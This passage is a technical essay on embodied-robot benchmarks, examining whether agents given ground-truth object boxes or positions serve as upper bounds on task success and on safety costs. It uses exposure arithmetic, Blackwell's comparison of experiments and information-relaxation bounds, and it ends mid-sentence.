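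Even with G and E from the same episodes, the split would be approximate. SPOC's boxed agent trained on perfect boxes, so it had no reason to learn that a box might be wrong. An agent trained on Detic's output might cope better with Detic's mistakes, so G − E may attribute to the detector some failures caused by training on perfect boxes. An episode can also have two potential causes of failure. If the robot never enters the target's room, the failure counts towards the unrepaired part even if the detector would have missed the target there too. A better explorer would reach the room and then fail because of the detector, so the detector's share could grow without any change to the detector. The unrepaired part also depends on the agent. On CHORES-S navigation, it is 15.0 points for SPOC and 4.5 for PoliFormer with text and box.

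### Swapping the detector and nothing else

In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of separate training runs. Their robot uses colour and depth images and its known position to build a labelled map of its surroundings. In one set of experiments, a hand-written rule chooses where on the map the robot goes next. The rule needs no training, so the researchers could replace the detector without changing the rest of the system.

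This system was tested on Gibson, a set of simulated indoor scenes. Replacing the standard Mask R-CNN detector with a version trained further on Gibson images raised success from 77.7% to 83.8% with a rule that heads for the corners of the map, and from 71.2% to 79.9% with a rule that heads for the edge of explored space. Success varied only between 83.4% and 85.2% across changes to a learned policy's map format, action space, network or reward.

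Wang and colleagues did not test exact labels, so their results give no value for G. They did inspect 1,000 episodes by hand and judged 120 to be failures:

| Cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Detector mislabelled an object, most often a bed as a sofa | 68 |
| Robot became trapped in a narrow space | 17 |
| Robot ran out of steps before exploring everything | 15 |
| Robot went to the wrong floor | 11 |
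| Robot found the target but did not stop | 7 |
| Map error | 2 |

If all 68 mislabelled episodes had succeeded with perfect labels, the success rate would have risen from 88.0% to 94.8%. Detection errors therefore lowered success by at most about 6.8 points, and probably somewhat less, since some of those episodes would have failed for another reason. Detection errors account for 57% of the failures, which broadly agrees with what Ehsani and colleagues concluded about SPOC, even though the robot, sensors and software are different.

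Wang and colleagues also asked five robotics researchers to steer the simulated robot using the same colour and depth images. The five researchers found the target 98.0% of the time on a subset of the episodes. The images evidently contain enough information to find almost every target, so better recognition could, in principle, get most of what an exact box would add on this benchmark from the cameras.

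## Measuring what target boxes do to safety

Exact target boxes raised success in every comparison above where the robot had a target to find, but their effect on safety is less consistent. The main evidence is the SafeVLA table, because it compares two SPOC agents with and without boxes on all three Safety-CHORES tasks. Success rates (SR) are in percent, and cumulative cost (CC) is the average number of violations per episode.

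| Agent | Task | SR, cameras only | SR, exact boxes | CC, cameras only | CC, exact boxes | Change in CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | Safety-ObjNav | 58.4 | 81.5 | 14.618 | 23.544 | +61% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | Safety-PickUp | 88.3 | 90.0 | 6.111 | 13.912 | +128% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | Safety-Fetch | 14.0 | 59.7 | 32.413 | 40.114 | +24% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-L | Safety-ObjNav | 38.0 | 84.9 | 17.594 | 17.497 | −1% |
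| SPOC-SigLIP-L | Safety-PickUp | 83.0 | 91.8 | 5.713 | 3.888 | −32% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-L | Safety-Fetch | 13.5 | 56.1 | 41.391 | 26.607 | −36% |

Success rises in all six pairs, by amounts broadly similar to those Ehsani and colleagues found on the original benchmark. Cost rises in three pairs, barely changes in one and falls in two.

Whether boxes raise or lower the number of safety violations depends more on the agent than on the task. With boxes, violations rise on all three tasks for SigLIP-S, while for SigLIP-L they stay level on one task and fall on the other two. Both agents use the same type of image encoder, but SigLIP-L's training data covered far more object categories. On Safety-Fetch, both agents succeed about 14% of the time without boxes and just under 60% with them, yet violations rise by 7.7 for SigLIP-S and fall by 14.8 for SigLIP-L. These similar success rates are evidence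 against the explanation that boxes make SigLIP-L safer because it has more trouble recognising objects by itself.

The six pairs are probably not six independent tests either. Ehsani and colleagues trained each boxed SPOC agent on several tasks at once. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the table compares only two pairs of networks, and one clumsy network could account for all three increases.

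### Why more success can mean more or fewer collisions

A target box can prevent collisions by shortening the search. A robot that recognises the mug the first time it comes into view does not have to drive back through the same doorways looking for it. But a robot with the box also reaches the mug more often, and mugs tend to stand on tables, among glasses and chairs that the robot could not have hit if it had never got there.

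A simple model of exposure, meaning the opportunity an agent has to cause harm, combines the two effects. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the target without a box, and p′ the share with one. Let c_a be the mean cost of an episode in which the agent arrives at the target, and c_s the mean cost of an episode in which it only searches. The mean cost per episode is then

C = p·c_a + (1 − p)·c_s without the box, and

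C′ = p′·c_a + (1 − p′)·c_s with it.

Subtracting one from the other gives

C′ − C = (p′ − p)(c_a − c_s).

If the box helps the agent reach the target, p′ − p is positive. Cost therefore rises if episodes where the agent reaches the target have a higher average cost than episodes where it doesn't, and falls if they have a lower one.

Suppose the target box raises the share of episodes that reach the target from 0.5 to 1, and an episode that reaches it has 4 violations. If a failed search has 1 violation, the mean rises from 2.5 to 4 violations per episode. If a failed search has 6, the mean falls from 5 to 4. In both cases, the agent handles the clutter around the target as well as it did without the box.

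A failed search can add few safety violations or many. An agent that mistakes a bowl for the mug and ends the episode early has little time to hit anything, but one that gets stuck in a corner and keeps pushing can add a violation at every step until the 600-step limit.

The model assumes that c_a and c_s stay the same when the agent gets a box. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, and they break costs down by success and failure only for their own method, ISA, and for FLaRe. FLaRe's failed episodes tended to have higher costs, with a correlation of −0.39 between success and cost. For ISA, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.014). Zhang and colleagues treat ISA's cost as unrelated to success because they use a 1% significance threshold, but the result would be significant at the more common 5%.

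SPOC's results also give a rough idea of how success affects violations. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on episodes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where almost no agent succeeded, and SPOC averaged 14.63 violations. The camera-only agent with a DINOv2 encoder averaged 13.50 on ordinary Safety-ObjNav episodes and completed 43% of them. If failed episodes average the same number of violations in both settings, its successful episodes average about 12.0. Success would then make little difference to violations, and even a large gain in success rate should lower the average by only about one. The change for SigLIP-L on Safety-ObjNav was close to this, but violations for SigLIP-S rose by 8.9.

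### Cost per episode and cost per success

Whether boxes make an agent safer can also depend on the safety metric. One such metric, cost per success, is mean cumulative cost divided by success rate (SR). If a robot's owner repeats a failed request until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, the robot needs 1/SR attempts on average. Cost per success is then the expected number of violations per completed task.

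| Agent and task | Change in cost per episode | Cost per success, cameras only | Cost per success, exact boxes | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-S, Safety-ObjNav | +61% | 25.0 | 28.9 | +15% |
| SigLIP-S, Safety-PickUp | +128% | 6.9 | 15.5 | +123% |
| SigLIP-S, Safety-Fetch | +24% | 232 | 67 | −71% |
| SigLIP-L, Safety-ObjNav | −1% | 46.3 | 20.6 | −55% |
| SigLIP-L, Safety-PickUp | −32% | 6.9 | 4.2 | −38% |
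| SigLIP-L, Safety-Fetch | −36% | 307 | 47 | −85% |

For SigLIP-S on Safety-Fetch, boxes look harmful by violations per episode but helpful by violations per success. They raise violations per episode by 24%, from about 32 to about 40, but reduce the average number of episodes needed to fetch one object from about seven to fewer than two. Violations per object fetched therefore fall from about 232 to about 67. Across the table, boxes look harmful in three pairs by violations per episode and in two by violations per success.

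Cost per episode better measures what happens each time someone gives the robot an order, whether or not the robot succeeds. Cost per success suits settings where the task has to get done eventually, but it assumes that trying again helps. That may be false for a robot that cannot recognise the mug and will fail the same way next time.

Cost per success is also unstable when successes are rare. The camera-only SigLIP-S agent completed about 24 of 172 fetch episodes, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 10% to 20%. That uncertainty alone means its cost per success could be between about 160 and 340. The whole range is well above 67, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance results in a few fetches.

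### What exposure cannot explain

The exposure model puts a limit on how much cost can rise. Dividing C′ by p′ gives

C′/p′ = c_a + c_s(1 − p′)/p′,

which can only fall or stay the same as p′ grows. Reaching the target and succeeding are nearly the same thing in Safety-ObjNav, so cost per success should not rise there. For SigLIP-S it does. Even if every failed search had cost nothing, the model would allow cost per episode to grow from 14.6 to at most 20.4, and the boxed agent averaged 23.5.

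Safety-PickUp is a clearer exception. The robot starts in front of the target, so p and p′ are both about 1 and the model predicts no change in cost, but cost more than doubled for one agent and fell by a third for the other.

The remaining pairs are arithmetically possible but look odd when compared. If we substitute success for reaching the target, the SigLIP-S results on Safety-Fetch would require about 47 violations per success and 30 per failure, while the SigLIP-L results would require about 11 and 46. Two agents with the same encoder and similar success rates would have to behave very differently on the same task.

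So something else must have changed, at least for some of the agents. If c_a′ and c_s′ are the costs of the two kinds of episode once the agent has a box, the full difference is

C′ − C = (p′ − p)(c_a − c_s) + p′(c_a′ − c_a) + (1 − p′)(c_s′ − c_s).

The added terms cover changes in the cost of each kind of episode, which we can expect for several reasons. The targets that an agent reaches only with a box are probably harder ones, at the end of longer routes. An agent with a box in view may drive straight at it, as PoliFormer's box-only version did. When the target stays hidden, the boxed agent may search more rooms before giving up, as Ehsani and colleagues' agent seems to have done. And since the boxed and camera-only agents are separately trained networks, one may drive worse than the other.

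A different experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids the last of these problems. They replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, which is somewhat like the reverse of adding a box, because it makes the agent less certain what to look for while the network stays the same. SPOC's success rate fell from 43.0% to 34.0%, and its cost fell from 13.5 to 11.4. FLaRe's success rate fell from 82.2% to 57.0%, but its cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5.

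Exposure correctly predicts the direction of the change for FLaRe. FLaRe averaged 71.7 violations in the episodes designed to make every agent fail, so additional failures should add many violations. The change for SPOC is small and may be noise. Using a synonym is different from removing a box, but the experiment shows that the same change in the information agents have about the target can affect their safety very differently, even without retraining.

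An exact target box should also prevent most cases in which agents misidentify the target and end up handling dangerous equipment, a hazard Zhang and colleagues describe. This can't reduce total violations much, because dangerous equipment accounts for only 0.2 of the 13.3 violations per episode in their breakdown for SPOC.

### How much of the difference could be chance

Zhang and colleagues report a single average for each entry in their main table, without confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs. The 171 to 200 test episodes per task would be plenty if most episodes had similar numbers of violations, but a few episodes with many violations can dominate the average.

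The largest relative increase is for SigLIP-S on Safety-PickUp. The increase is 7.8 violations per episode, or about 1,330 over the 171 test episodes. Three episodes in which the agent stays stuck in a corner would be enough to produce all of it.

Some episodes seem to have very high costs. Zhang and colleagues report that no ISA episode had a cost above 10 and that ISA's worst case was 1/35 of FLaRe's, so FLaRe's worst episode may have had as many as 350 violations. One such episode in a set of 200 raises the average by 1.75.

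A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the standard deviation of cost between episodes is twice the mean, which is only a guess, the six differences compare with their standard errors as follows:

| Agent | Safety-ObjNav | Safety-PickUp | Safety-Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-S | +2.3 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| SigLIP-L | 0.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 |

Under this guess, only SigLIP-S's increases on navigation and pick-up are clearly larger than the noise, and these are the pairs that exposure explains worst. The calculation treats the two agents' episodes as independent, but both agents probably faced the same episodes, so the true standard errors could be somewhat smaller.

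The average costs also vary between the paper's tables. FLaRe's cost is 12.36 in the main table, and 12.01 and 13.02 in two later analyses that seem to use the same task. SPOC's is listed as both 13.50 and 13.28. If these are repeated evaluations, a difference of about one violation per episode means little on Safety-ObjNav.

None of this accounts for the variation from retraining the networks. The room-visit task served as a control for success. The closest equivalent for safety is Safety-PickUp, where the box does little to raise success, yet cost changed by +128% and −32%. Differences of that size may well come from training variation. The six pairs are therefore good evidence that boxes raise success, but they don't show whether boxes make SPOC safer or more dangerous.

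### When the robot knows exactly where a person is

A different navigation task measures exposure better, because its results include uncertainty and how long the robot was near the hazard. In *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), a simulated Boston Dynamics Spot robot had to find a person walking through a house and then follow them at a distance of 1 to 2 metres. The privileged input is the person's exact distance and direction, which the robot receives at every step, even through walls. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end with the robot hitting the person.

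Here the robot must follow a person without colliding with them, so exact information about the person could make it much safer. *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (Scofano, Sampieri et al., 2024) compares agents with and without this information. An episode succeeds if the robot finds the person and follows them for the required 400 steps. All figures are percentages, and the collision rate of the first agent with exact information comes from Puig et al.

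| Agent | Success, no exact information | Success, exact information | Collisions, no exact information | Collisions, exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 55 | 48 | 51 |
| Baseline with proximity tasks | 41 | 63 | 58 | 58 |
| SDA | 43 | 50 | 57 | 61 |

The proximity tasks are extra training tasks in which the agent predicts its distance-related risk and the person's direction. SDA (Social Dynamics Adaptation) is Scofano and colleagues' method. They first train it with a compressed version of the person's exact recent path. Then they freeze the part of the network that controls movement and train a small additional network to estimate the compressed path from the robot's observations and actions. Both SDA entries therefore use the same movement policy, so separate training of that policy can't explain the difference between them.

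Success rises in all three pairs, by 7 to 22 points, and collisions do not fall in any of them. Each collision rate has a reported uncertainty of about 2 or 3 points, so the small increases in collisions could be due to chance. But there is no sign that exact information about the person makes the robot less likely to hit them.

Puig and colleagues' tests with individual sensors removed suggest why. The robot was worst at finding the person when it lacked the person's position, and it tended to collide more and follow less when it lacked the camera on its arm. So the exact position helped mostly with the search, while avoiding close-range collisions depended more on the camera. Even a hand-written controller with a full map and the person's exact location hit the person in 52% of episodes.

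Some of those collisions may have been hard to avoid no matter how much information the robot had, because the simulated people ignored it and could walk into it. When Scofano and colleagues made the people avoid the robot, SDA's collision rate fell from 57% to 37%.

Scofano and colleagues also tested the effect of exposure fairly directly, in a comparison where neither SDA nor the baseline receives exact positions at test time. SDA finds people more often and follows them for longer, an average of 390 steps against 218, but it also collides in more episodes, 57% against 48%. An episode normally continues after the required 400 steps of following, which gives a good follower more time to hit someone. When they ended each episode at 400 steps of following, the collision rates were 39% for SDA and 38% for the baseline, so nearly all of the difference had come from the extra time.

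The baseline with exact positions collides slightly more per episode than the one without them, but about 30% less per unit of time spent following the person. It follows the person for 44% of the maximum possible time, compared with 29% without exact positions. Dividing the collision rate by this share gives 1.16 with exact positions and 1.66 without. The second comparison assumes that most collisions happen while the robot is following.

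In another test, Scofano and colleagues added random errors to the bounding box that marks the person in the robot's view. SDA found the person less often, but its collision rate halved, from 57% to 28%. They attribute the improvement to SDA spending less time following the person, which is probably part of the explanation. But following time fell only from 39% to 30% of the maximum, so collisions also became rarer relative to time spent following. The agents with noisy inputs had a further million steps of training, which may have made SDA's movement more cautious. The baseline's collision rate fell only from 48% to 44% under the same treatment.

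### Boxes around every object

Boxes may affect safety differently when they mark hazards as well as the target. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in which a vision-language model plans household tasks one step at a time from images of the scene. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, such as an oil bottle standing on the stove that the agent is about to use. The agent chooses from 18 ready-made skills such as opening or placing something, so it does not have to steer around furniture.

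In one experiment, Lu and colleagues added bounding boxes for all the movable or usable objects in view. A plate in a closed cabinet gets no box until the agent opens the cabinet. The boxes raised "safety awareness" by an average of 13.5% (probably percentage points). Safety awareness is the share of a scenario's risks that the model names before it starts planning. For Gemini-2.5-pro, it rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. Captions that the models wrote for themselves did not help and often lowered awareness.

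This is encouraging, but awareness measures what a model writes about risks, as judged by GPT-4, not what the agent then does. The two can differ widely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 50.2% of the risks in the main results but completed none of the tasks when instructed to reason about safety first. Lu and colleagues report clear gains in safe behaviour from another aid, an exact written description of the scene's initial layout, but they suspect that it reveals some of the answers.

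The result is also weak evidence about target boxes. In the stove example, a box around the pan would give the agent no information about the oil bottle, while boxes around everything would draw attention to the bottle. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may gain less from boxes if they already recognise most of what is in the picture, just as PoliFormer gained less than SPOC.

### Taking visual information away

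If better information makes agents safer, worse information should make them more dangerous. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForesightSafety-VLA* with vision-language-action models that control robot arms at a table. They changed the lighting, the appearance of objects and the camera's view, and added patches designed to mislead the model. These changes affected only the images, so the hazards and the space around them stayed the same.

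Safety cost rose as the images got worse. It rose earlier and more sharply than when Lyu and colleagues varied the instruction, and it began rising before the rate of safe successes had fully collapsed. A model could therefore still seem to work reasonably well after its movements had become riskier. Changing the scene layout had the largest effect, while ordinary rewording of the instruction had little. These comparisons cover five models and ten scenarios, with 50 episodes for each combination of model, task and setting.

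Lyu and colleagues define cost differently from SafeVLA. Their cost starts to accumulate when the robot enters a warning zone around a hazard, before it breaks any rule, and grows as the robot goes deeper into the zone. They also measure risk exposure time, the number of steps during which at least one safety margin is too small. In one episode, an arm lifted a pot but spent about 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard. It was too close to a heat source for about 40% of the episode without ever crossing the limit there. A count of violations would have included only a brief crossing of a spatial boundary.

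Their results also bear on whether failures are cheaper than successes. The share of episodes with a violation was higher among failures for all four models with full results:

| Model | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| RDT | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| DP | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| ACT | 37.5% | 54.4% |

In the exposure model, this resembles the case where c_s is larger than c_a, so turning failures into successes should reduce harm. The models that succeeded more often were safer overall, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on good perception and control than on filters added afterwards. The same pattern may not hold for household search, because a robot arm at a table is close to the hazards whether it succeeds or fails, while a mobile robot that fails to find a mug may never go near the glasses.

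The visual changes also affected everything the models could see, including the obstacles. These changes show that poor vision can be dangerous, but a target box improves only one part of vision.

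## What a privileged agent is an upper bound on

Researchers often call an agent with ground-truth information an upper bound, or an oracle. A short proof supports this usage for both success and safety, but only for the best possible policy with that information. The proof doesn't cover the agents in a results table, which were trained, often without regard to safety.

### The proof

A camera policy π(a | l, h) chooses each action from the instruction l and the history h of images, body readings and past actions. A boxed policy π′(a | l, h, g) can also use g, the ground-truth boxes received so far. Let V_cam and V_box be the highest expected rewards that camera and boxed policies can achieve, respectively. The reward could be 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

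1. Take any camera policy π.
2. Build a boxed policy that ignores its boxes: π′(a | l, h, g) = π(a | l, h), whatever g is.
3. The two policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities. The boxes don't change anything in the house, so both policies produce the same episodes on average and earn the same expected reward.
4. Every reward within reach of a camera policy is therefore within reach of a boxed one, and so V_box ≥ V_cam.

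For the boxed agent to be an upper bound on the camera agent, both must have the same house, robot, actions and reward. The boxed agent must also keep all the camera agent's inputs, which rules out PoliFormer's BoxNav version, because its box replaces the name of the target category. Finally, the boxed agent must be able to ignore the box without doing worse than if it had no box. An exact box from a simulator meets this condition because it takes no time away from anything else, but a box on a physical robot may not, since perception takes time. Park and colleagues measured 49 milliseconds per step for the tracking and filtering in KNOWS, their safety filter for robot arms, in a control loop that allows 50.

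The argument still holds under a cost limit. Zhang and colleagues call a policy feasible if its expected cost stays within the limit for every safety constraint. The boxed copy of a feasible camera policy has the same expected cost, so it is feasible too. Adding boxes can therefore only enlarge the set of feasible policies, so it cannot lower the best reward under the limit. For the same reason, it cannot raise the lowest cost at which an agent can reach a given success rate.

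An invented example shows how this fits with boxed agents that break more things. A mug stands among glasses, and in half of the episodes the light is too poor for the cameras to pick it out. A fast grasp always gets the mug but knocks over two glasses. A slow grasp gets it 90% of the time and knocks over none. An agent without boxes has nothing to gain from grasping in the dark, so it ends those episodes, while an agent with boxes can grasp in all of them. The best policies then achieve the following:

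| Goal of training | Cameras only | With exact boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no cost limit | 50% success, 1 glass per episode | 100% success, 2 glasses per episode |
| Success, at most 1 glass per episode on average | 50% success, 1 glass per episode | 95% success, 1 glass per episode |
| Success, no glasses | 45% success, 0 glasses | 90% success, 0 glasses |

The box raises success under all three goals, as the proof requires. But without a cost limit, it also doubles the number of glasses knocked over, because the agent gets twice as many chances to hit them and has no reason to be careful.

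### Which information is better for every purpose

The proof is closely related to a result in statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell built on an idea of Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. In his sense, an experiment returns an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. If there are N possible states, a rule for turning observations into actions has N expected losses, one per state. Experiment α is "more informative" than β if, whatever actions are available, every list of N losses attainable with β is also attainable with α.

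Blackwell calls α sufficient for β if someone who sees only the result of α could, without knowing the state, use a random device to produce a result with the same distribution as β's. He proved that if α is sufficient for β, then α is always more informative than β, and that the converse holds when there are only two states. Sherman and Stein proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

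Images with boxes are sufficient for images alone, because an agent that has both can ignore the boxes. Blackwell's setting has one observation and one decision, while a robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the copying argument above is still needed. But his definition shows that the advantage holds whether the loss counts failed tasks, broken glasses or any mixture of the two, as long as the agent chooses its actions to minimise that loss.

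His results also imply that many pairs of information sources have no overall ranking. If neither source can be used to simulate the other, each is better for some purpose. This is usually true of a precise map from an hour ago and a rough map from a second ago, and which one is more useful depends on how much has moved.

In theory, the best possible camera policy would gain nothing from a box that a detector computes from the robot's own images, because the box adds no information to them. Yet SPOC completed more navigation trials on a physical robot when it had boxes from the Detic detector. If that gain is real, SPOC without the boxes was far from the best possible camera policy, and Detic extracted information from the images that SPOC had not learned to extract.

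### Bounds in stochastic control

Operations researchers use a similar argument to find out how far a practical policy is from the best one. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, applied it to problems such as managing stock when demand is uncertain and changing. They relax the rule that a decision can depend only on information available at the time, for example by letting the decision maker see future demand. The relaxed problem is often easier to solve, and its optimal value is an upper bound on what any policy that follows the rule can achieve. Simulating such a policy gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, and if the two bounds are close, the policy must be nearly optimal.

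The simplest version gives the decision maker perfect information. As *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) explains, one can sample many complete futures, find the best actions for each in hindsight, and average the results. The resulting bounds can be "quite loose", according to *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020). Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, attribute this to the high value of perfect information in many problems. The CHORES household tasks are an extreme case. SPOC's planners, which have full information, can complete every task, so the bound on success is an uninformative 100%.

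Brown and colleagues tighten the bound by adding a penalty for using information that the decision maker should not have. Suppose a player wins 1 for guessing a coin toss and 0 otherwise. An ordinary player averages 0.5, while a player who can see the coin averages 1. The penalty, which is subtracted from the payoff, equals the payoff minus 0.5, the average payoff of any guess. For an ordinary player, the penalty is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The player who sees the coin always wins 1 and loses 0.5 to the penalty, so the upper bound falls to 0.5, which is the ordinary player's true average. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) notes that, in general, the bound becomes exact if the penalty comes from the problem's true optimal values. Those values are usually what one is trying to find, so in practice the penalty has to be an approximation.

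Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2019), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to the kind of problem a camera-only robot faces. They point out that these problems are generally intractable, so people must settle for suboptimal policies and need a way to judge how good those policies are.

In all of this work, the upper bound comes from solving the relaxed problem, or at least from a proven bound on its solution. A boxed SPOC agent does neither. It is just one policy for the relaxed problem, so its score is a lower bound on V_box. The proof then gives two inequalities:

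score of the trained boxed agent ≤ V_box, and V_cam ≤ V_box.

Both quantities on the left are below V_box, but either could be the larger. A camera-only agent can therefore beat a trained agent that receives target boxes, and this would not contradict the proof.

### What a trained agent leaves open

The proof can also show that a boxed agent's score is not the ceiling. A boxed policy can copy any camera policy, so V_box is at least as high as the best result achieved without boxes. On the original fetch task, camera-only VLLR succeeded far more often than boxed SPOC, so a robot with exact boxes must be able to do about as well as VLLR.

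The gap is much larger for safety. On Safety-ObjNav, Zhang and colleagues' camera-only method, ISA, completed 86.5% of episodes with an average of 1.9 violations. A copy of ISA given ground-truth boxes would do the same, but the two SPOC agents given those boxes averaged about 9 and 13 times as many violations. These averages measure the safety of those two agents, but they are almost no evidence of how safe a robot with exact boxes could be.

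SPOC's training objective is part of the reason. SPOC learns to predict a planner's next action, and doesn't directly maximise success or minimise cost. Its lowest possible prediction loss is the conditional entropy H(a | l, h), the uncertainty that remains about the planner's action given what the agent has seen. With boxes, this becomes H(a | l, h, g), which can only be lower or the same. An ideal SPOC with boxes is therefore guaranteed to predict the planner at least as well as one without them. Better prediction should usually help it complete tasks, since the planner completes them. Whether better prediction also prevents collisions depends on how safely the planner drives, and on what the agent does after drifting away from the planner's route, where it has seen few examples.

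V_box also covers every possible training method, but a trained agent's score depends on its particular method, data and chance variation between training runs. Even with the same method, an agent can do worse with more information, as PoliFormer did on ArchitecTHOR when it had text as well as a box. The score of a SPOC agent given target boxes is therefore mostly evidence about SPOC.

### SafeVLA and imitation learning

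Zhang and colleagues include SPOC agents given ground-truth target boxes to show the "potential upper bound of IL methods", so their claim covers only imitation learning (IL). ISA isn't given boxes, yet it has a higher success rate than the best of these agents on all three tasks.

| Task | Best boxed SPOC agent | ISA, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Safety-PickUp | 91.8% | 92.8% |
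| Safety-Fetch | 59.7% | 63.7% |

This doesn't contradict the claim, because ISA adds reinforcement learning to an agent trained by imitation. The margins are also small, at about three episodes on Safety-ObjNav, two on Safety-PickUp and seven on Safety-Fetch, so ISA may be no better than the boxed agents at completing tasks. But even a tie would show that the boxed scores are not a limit for methods that use reinforcement learning.

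Among the imitation learners in the table, the claim holds for success rate, since every camera-only SPOC agent succeeds less often than either boxed agent on every task. The word "potential" is still needed because better training might raise the boxed agents' scores further.

A privileged agent's results are not an upper bound on safety, because an imitation learner without ground-truth boxes can commit fewer violations. The camera-only SPOC agent with a DINOv2 encoder averaged 13.5 violations on Safety-ObjNav and 14.0 on Safety-Fetch, fewer than either agent given boxes. Those two agents use a different image encoder, so the comparison doesn't show that boxes cause violations.

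### Exact information that goes out of date

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS and its baseline, which gets exact obstacle geometry only at the start of the episode, on four suites of robot-arm tasks. Each suite had versions with a static obstacle near the target, a static obstacle in the arm's path, and a moving obstacle. The figures are the percentages of episodes with a collision.

| Suite | Near target, exact at start | Near target, KNOWS | In path, exact at start | In path, KNOWS | Moving, exact at start | Moving, KNOWS | Moving, no filter |
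|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 84.5 |
| Object | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 48.5 |
| Goal | 9.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 90.0 |
| Long | 32.0 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 80.5 | 34.0 | 82.0 |

With static obstacles, the filter with exact geometry has fewer collisions than KNOWS in seven of the eight settings, with an average collision rate of about 21% against 27%. With moving obstacles, it does much worse than KNOWS in every suite. In three of the four suites, it is about as bad as having no filter. One of these is the Goal suite, where it collides in 90.5% of episodes and KNOWS in 30.5%.

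Both results make sense in Blackwell's terms. While the obstacle stays still, its exact starting position is also its current position. Once it moves, neither filter's information can be used to simulate the other's, because the baseline has no information about where the obstacle went, and KNOWS has only estimates of its shape and position. The baseline is therefore a reasonable reference for KNOWS when the obstacle is static, but not when it moves.

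A better reference would be a filter with all the inputs of KNOWS plus the exact geometry of every object, updated at each step. The results table doesn't include one. Even that filter would probably not reach zero collisions, because KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues report that the robot's elbow and upper arm occasionally hit things. These contacts may explain some of the exact filter's collisions in static scenes.

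### Exact costs during training

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) call an agent an "idealized upper bound" when its extra information exists only in training. They test it on Dubins-VL, a simple simulated task with a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The agent sees the scene from above and has to get the car to a goal while keeping a set distance from round obstacles.

Their method trains a critic, a network that estimates whether the car can still stay safe. The critic learns to approximate

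max over π of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ),

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. This is roughly the smallest safety margin that the best possible driving would leave, with later moments counting for less. If the critic's estimate for the car's chosen action is above a threshold δ, training improves the policy's reward. If it is below δ, training improves only safety. ShieldVLA estimates ℓ from a vision-language model's scores of the images, while the variant called "HJ (GT cost)" receives the exact distance.

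| Agent | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HJ (GT cost) | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.32 | 1.30 |

The exact-cost variant is slightly better on both measures. But across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.05 for ShieldVLA's success and 0.43 for its cost, so both differences could be due to chance. Tayal and Nambi write that ShieldVLA matches the variant's safety "by achieving zero cost", although both agents have nonzero costs in their table.

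The proof provides no bound in this case, because both agents receive the same inputs at test time. They choose from the same set of policies, so the best policy is the same for both. Exact costs may make that policy easier to learn, but they are not guaranteed to.

An appendix on the choice of δ suggests that the exact-cost variant is not an upper bound in practice either. Without exact costs, a threshold of 0.05 gave a success rate of 0.46 and a cost of 0.82, and a threshold of 0.15 gave 0.41 and 0.08. Both settings did better than the exact-cost variant on success rate and cost. However, the appendix defines success as reaching the goal, while the main results count an episode as a success only if it also had no violations. At the default threshold of 0.20, the appendix reports a success rate of 0.37, not 0.32, and leaves the cost blank. If the blank means zero, it would match the text's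 claim of zero cost, and the text may then describe different runs from the main table. It would also be fairer to tune δ for the exact-cost variant before calling it a bound.

Tayal and Nambi also describe an agent trained without any safety mechanism as an upper bound on task performance. This holds for the best achievable reward, since removing a constraint enlarges the set of feasible policies. But it does not apply to the success rate they report, which counts only safe episodes. The unconstrained agent has the lowest success rate of any method in four of the five environments, and succeeds only 8% of the time on Dubins-VL.

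### Whether to keep the term

One could conclude that nobody should call a trained agent an upper bound. Its score is strictly a lower bound on what its information makes possible, and camera-only agents have already passed several such scores. "Oracle" has much the same problem, as Park and colleagues' baseline shows. A reader who takes either term literally may think that a new method has beaten the best possible result, or that an agent given ground-truth boxes commits the fewest violations possible for a robot.

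This objection to the bare phrase is a good one, but boxed agents are still useful. Boxed SPOC gives a fair idea of how much better target detection could improve SPOC's success, and calling it an upper-bound reference warns readers not to rank it with the other methods. The term is sound if researchers name the quantity, the learner and the information, and make clear that the score is an estimate. For safety cost, they should use it only if the privileged agent was trained to reduce that cost. Neither boxed agent in the SafeVLA table was trained to do so.

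A template could read:

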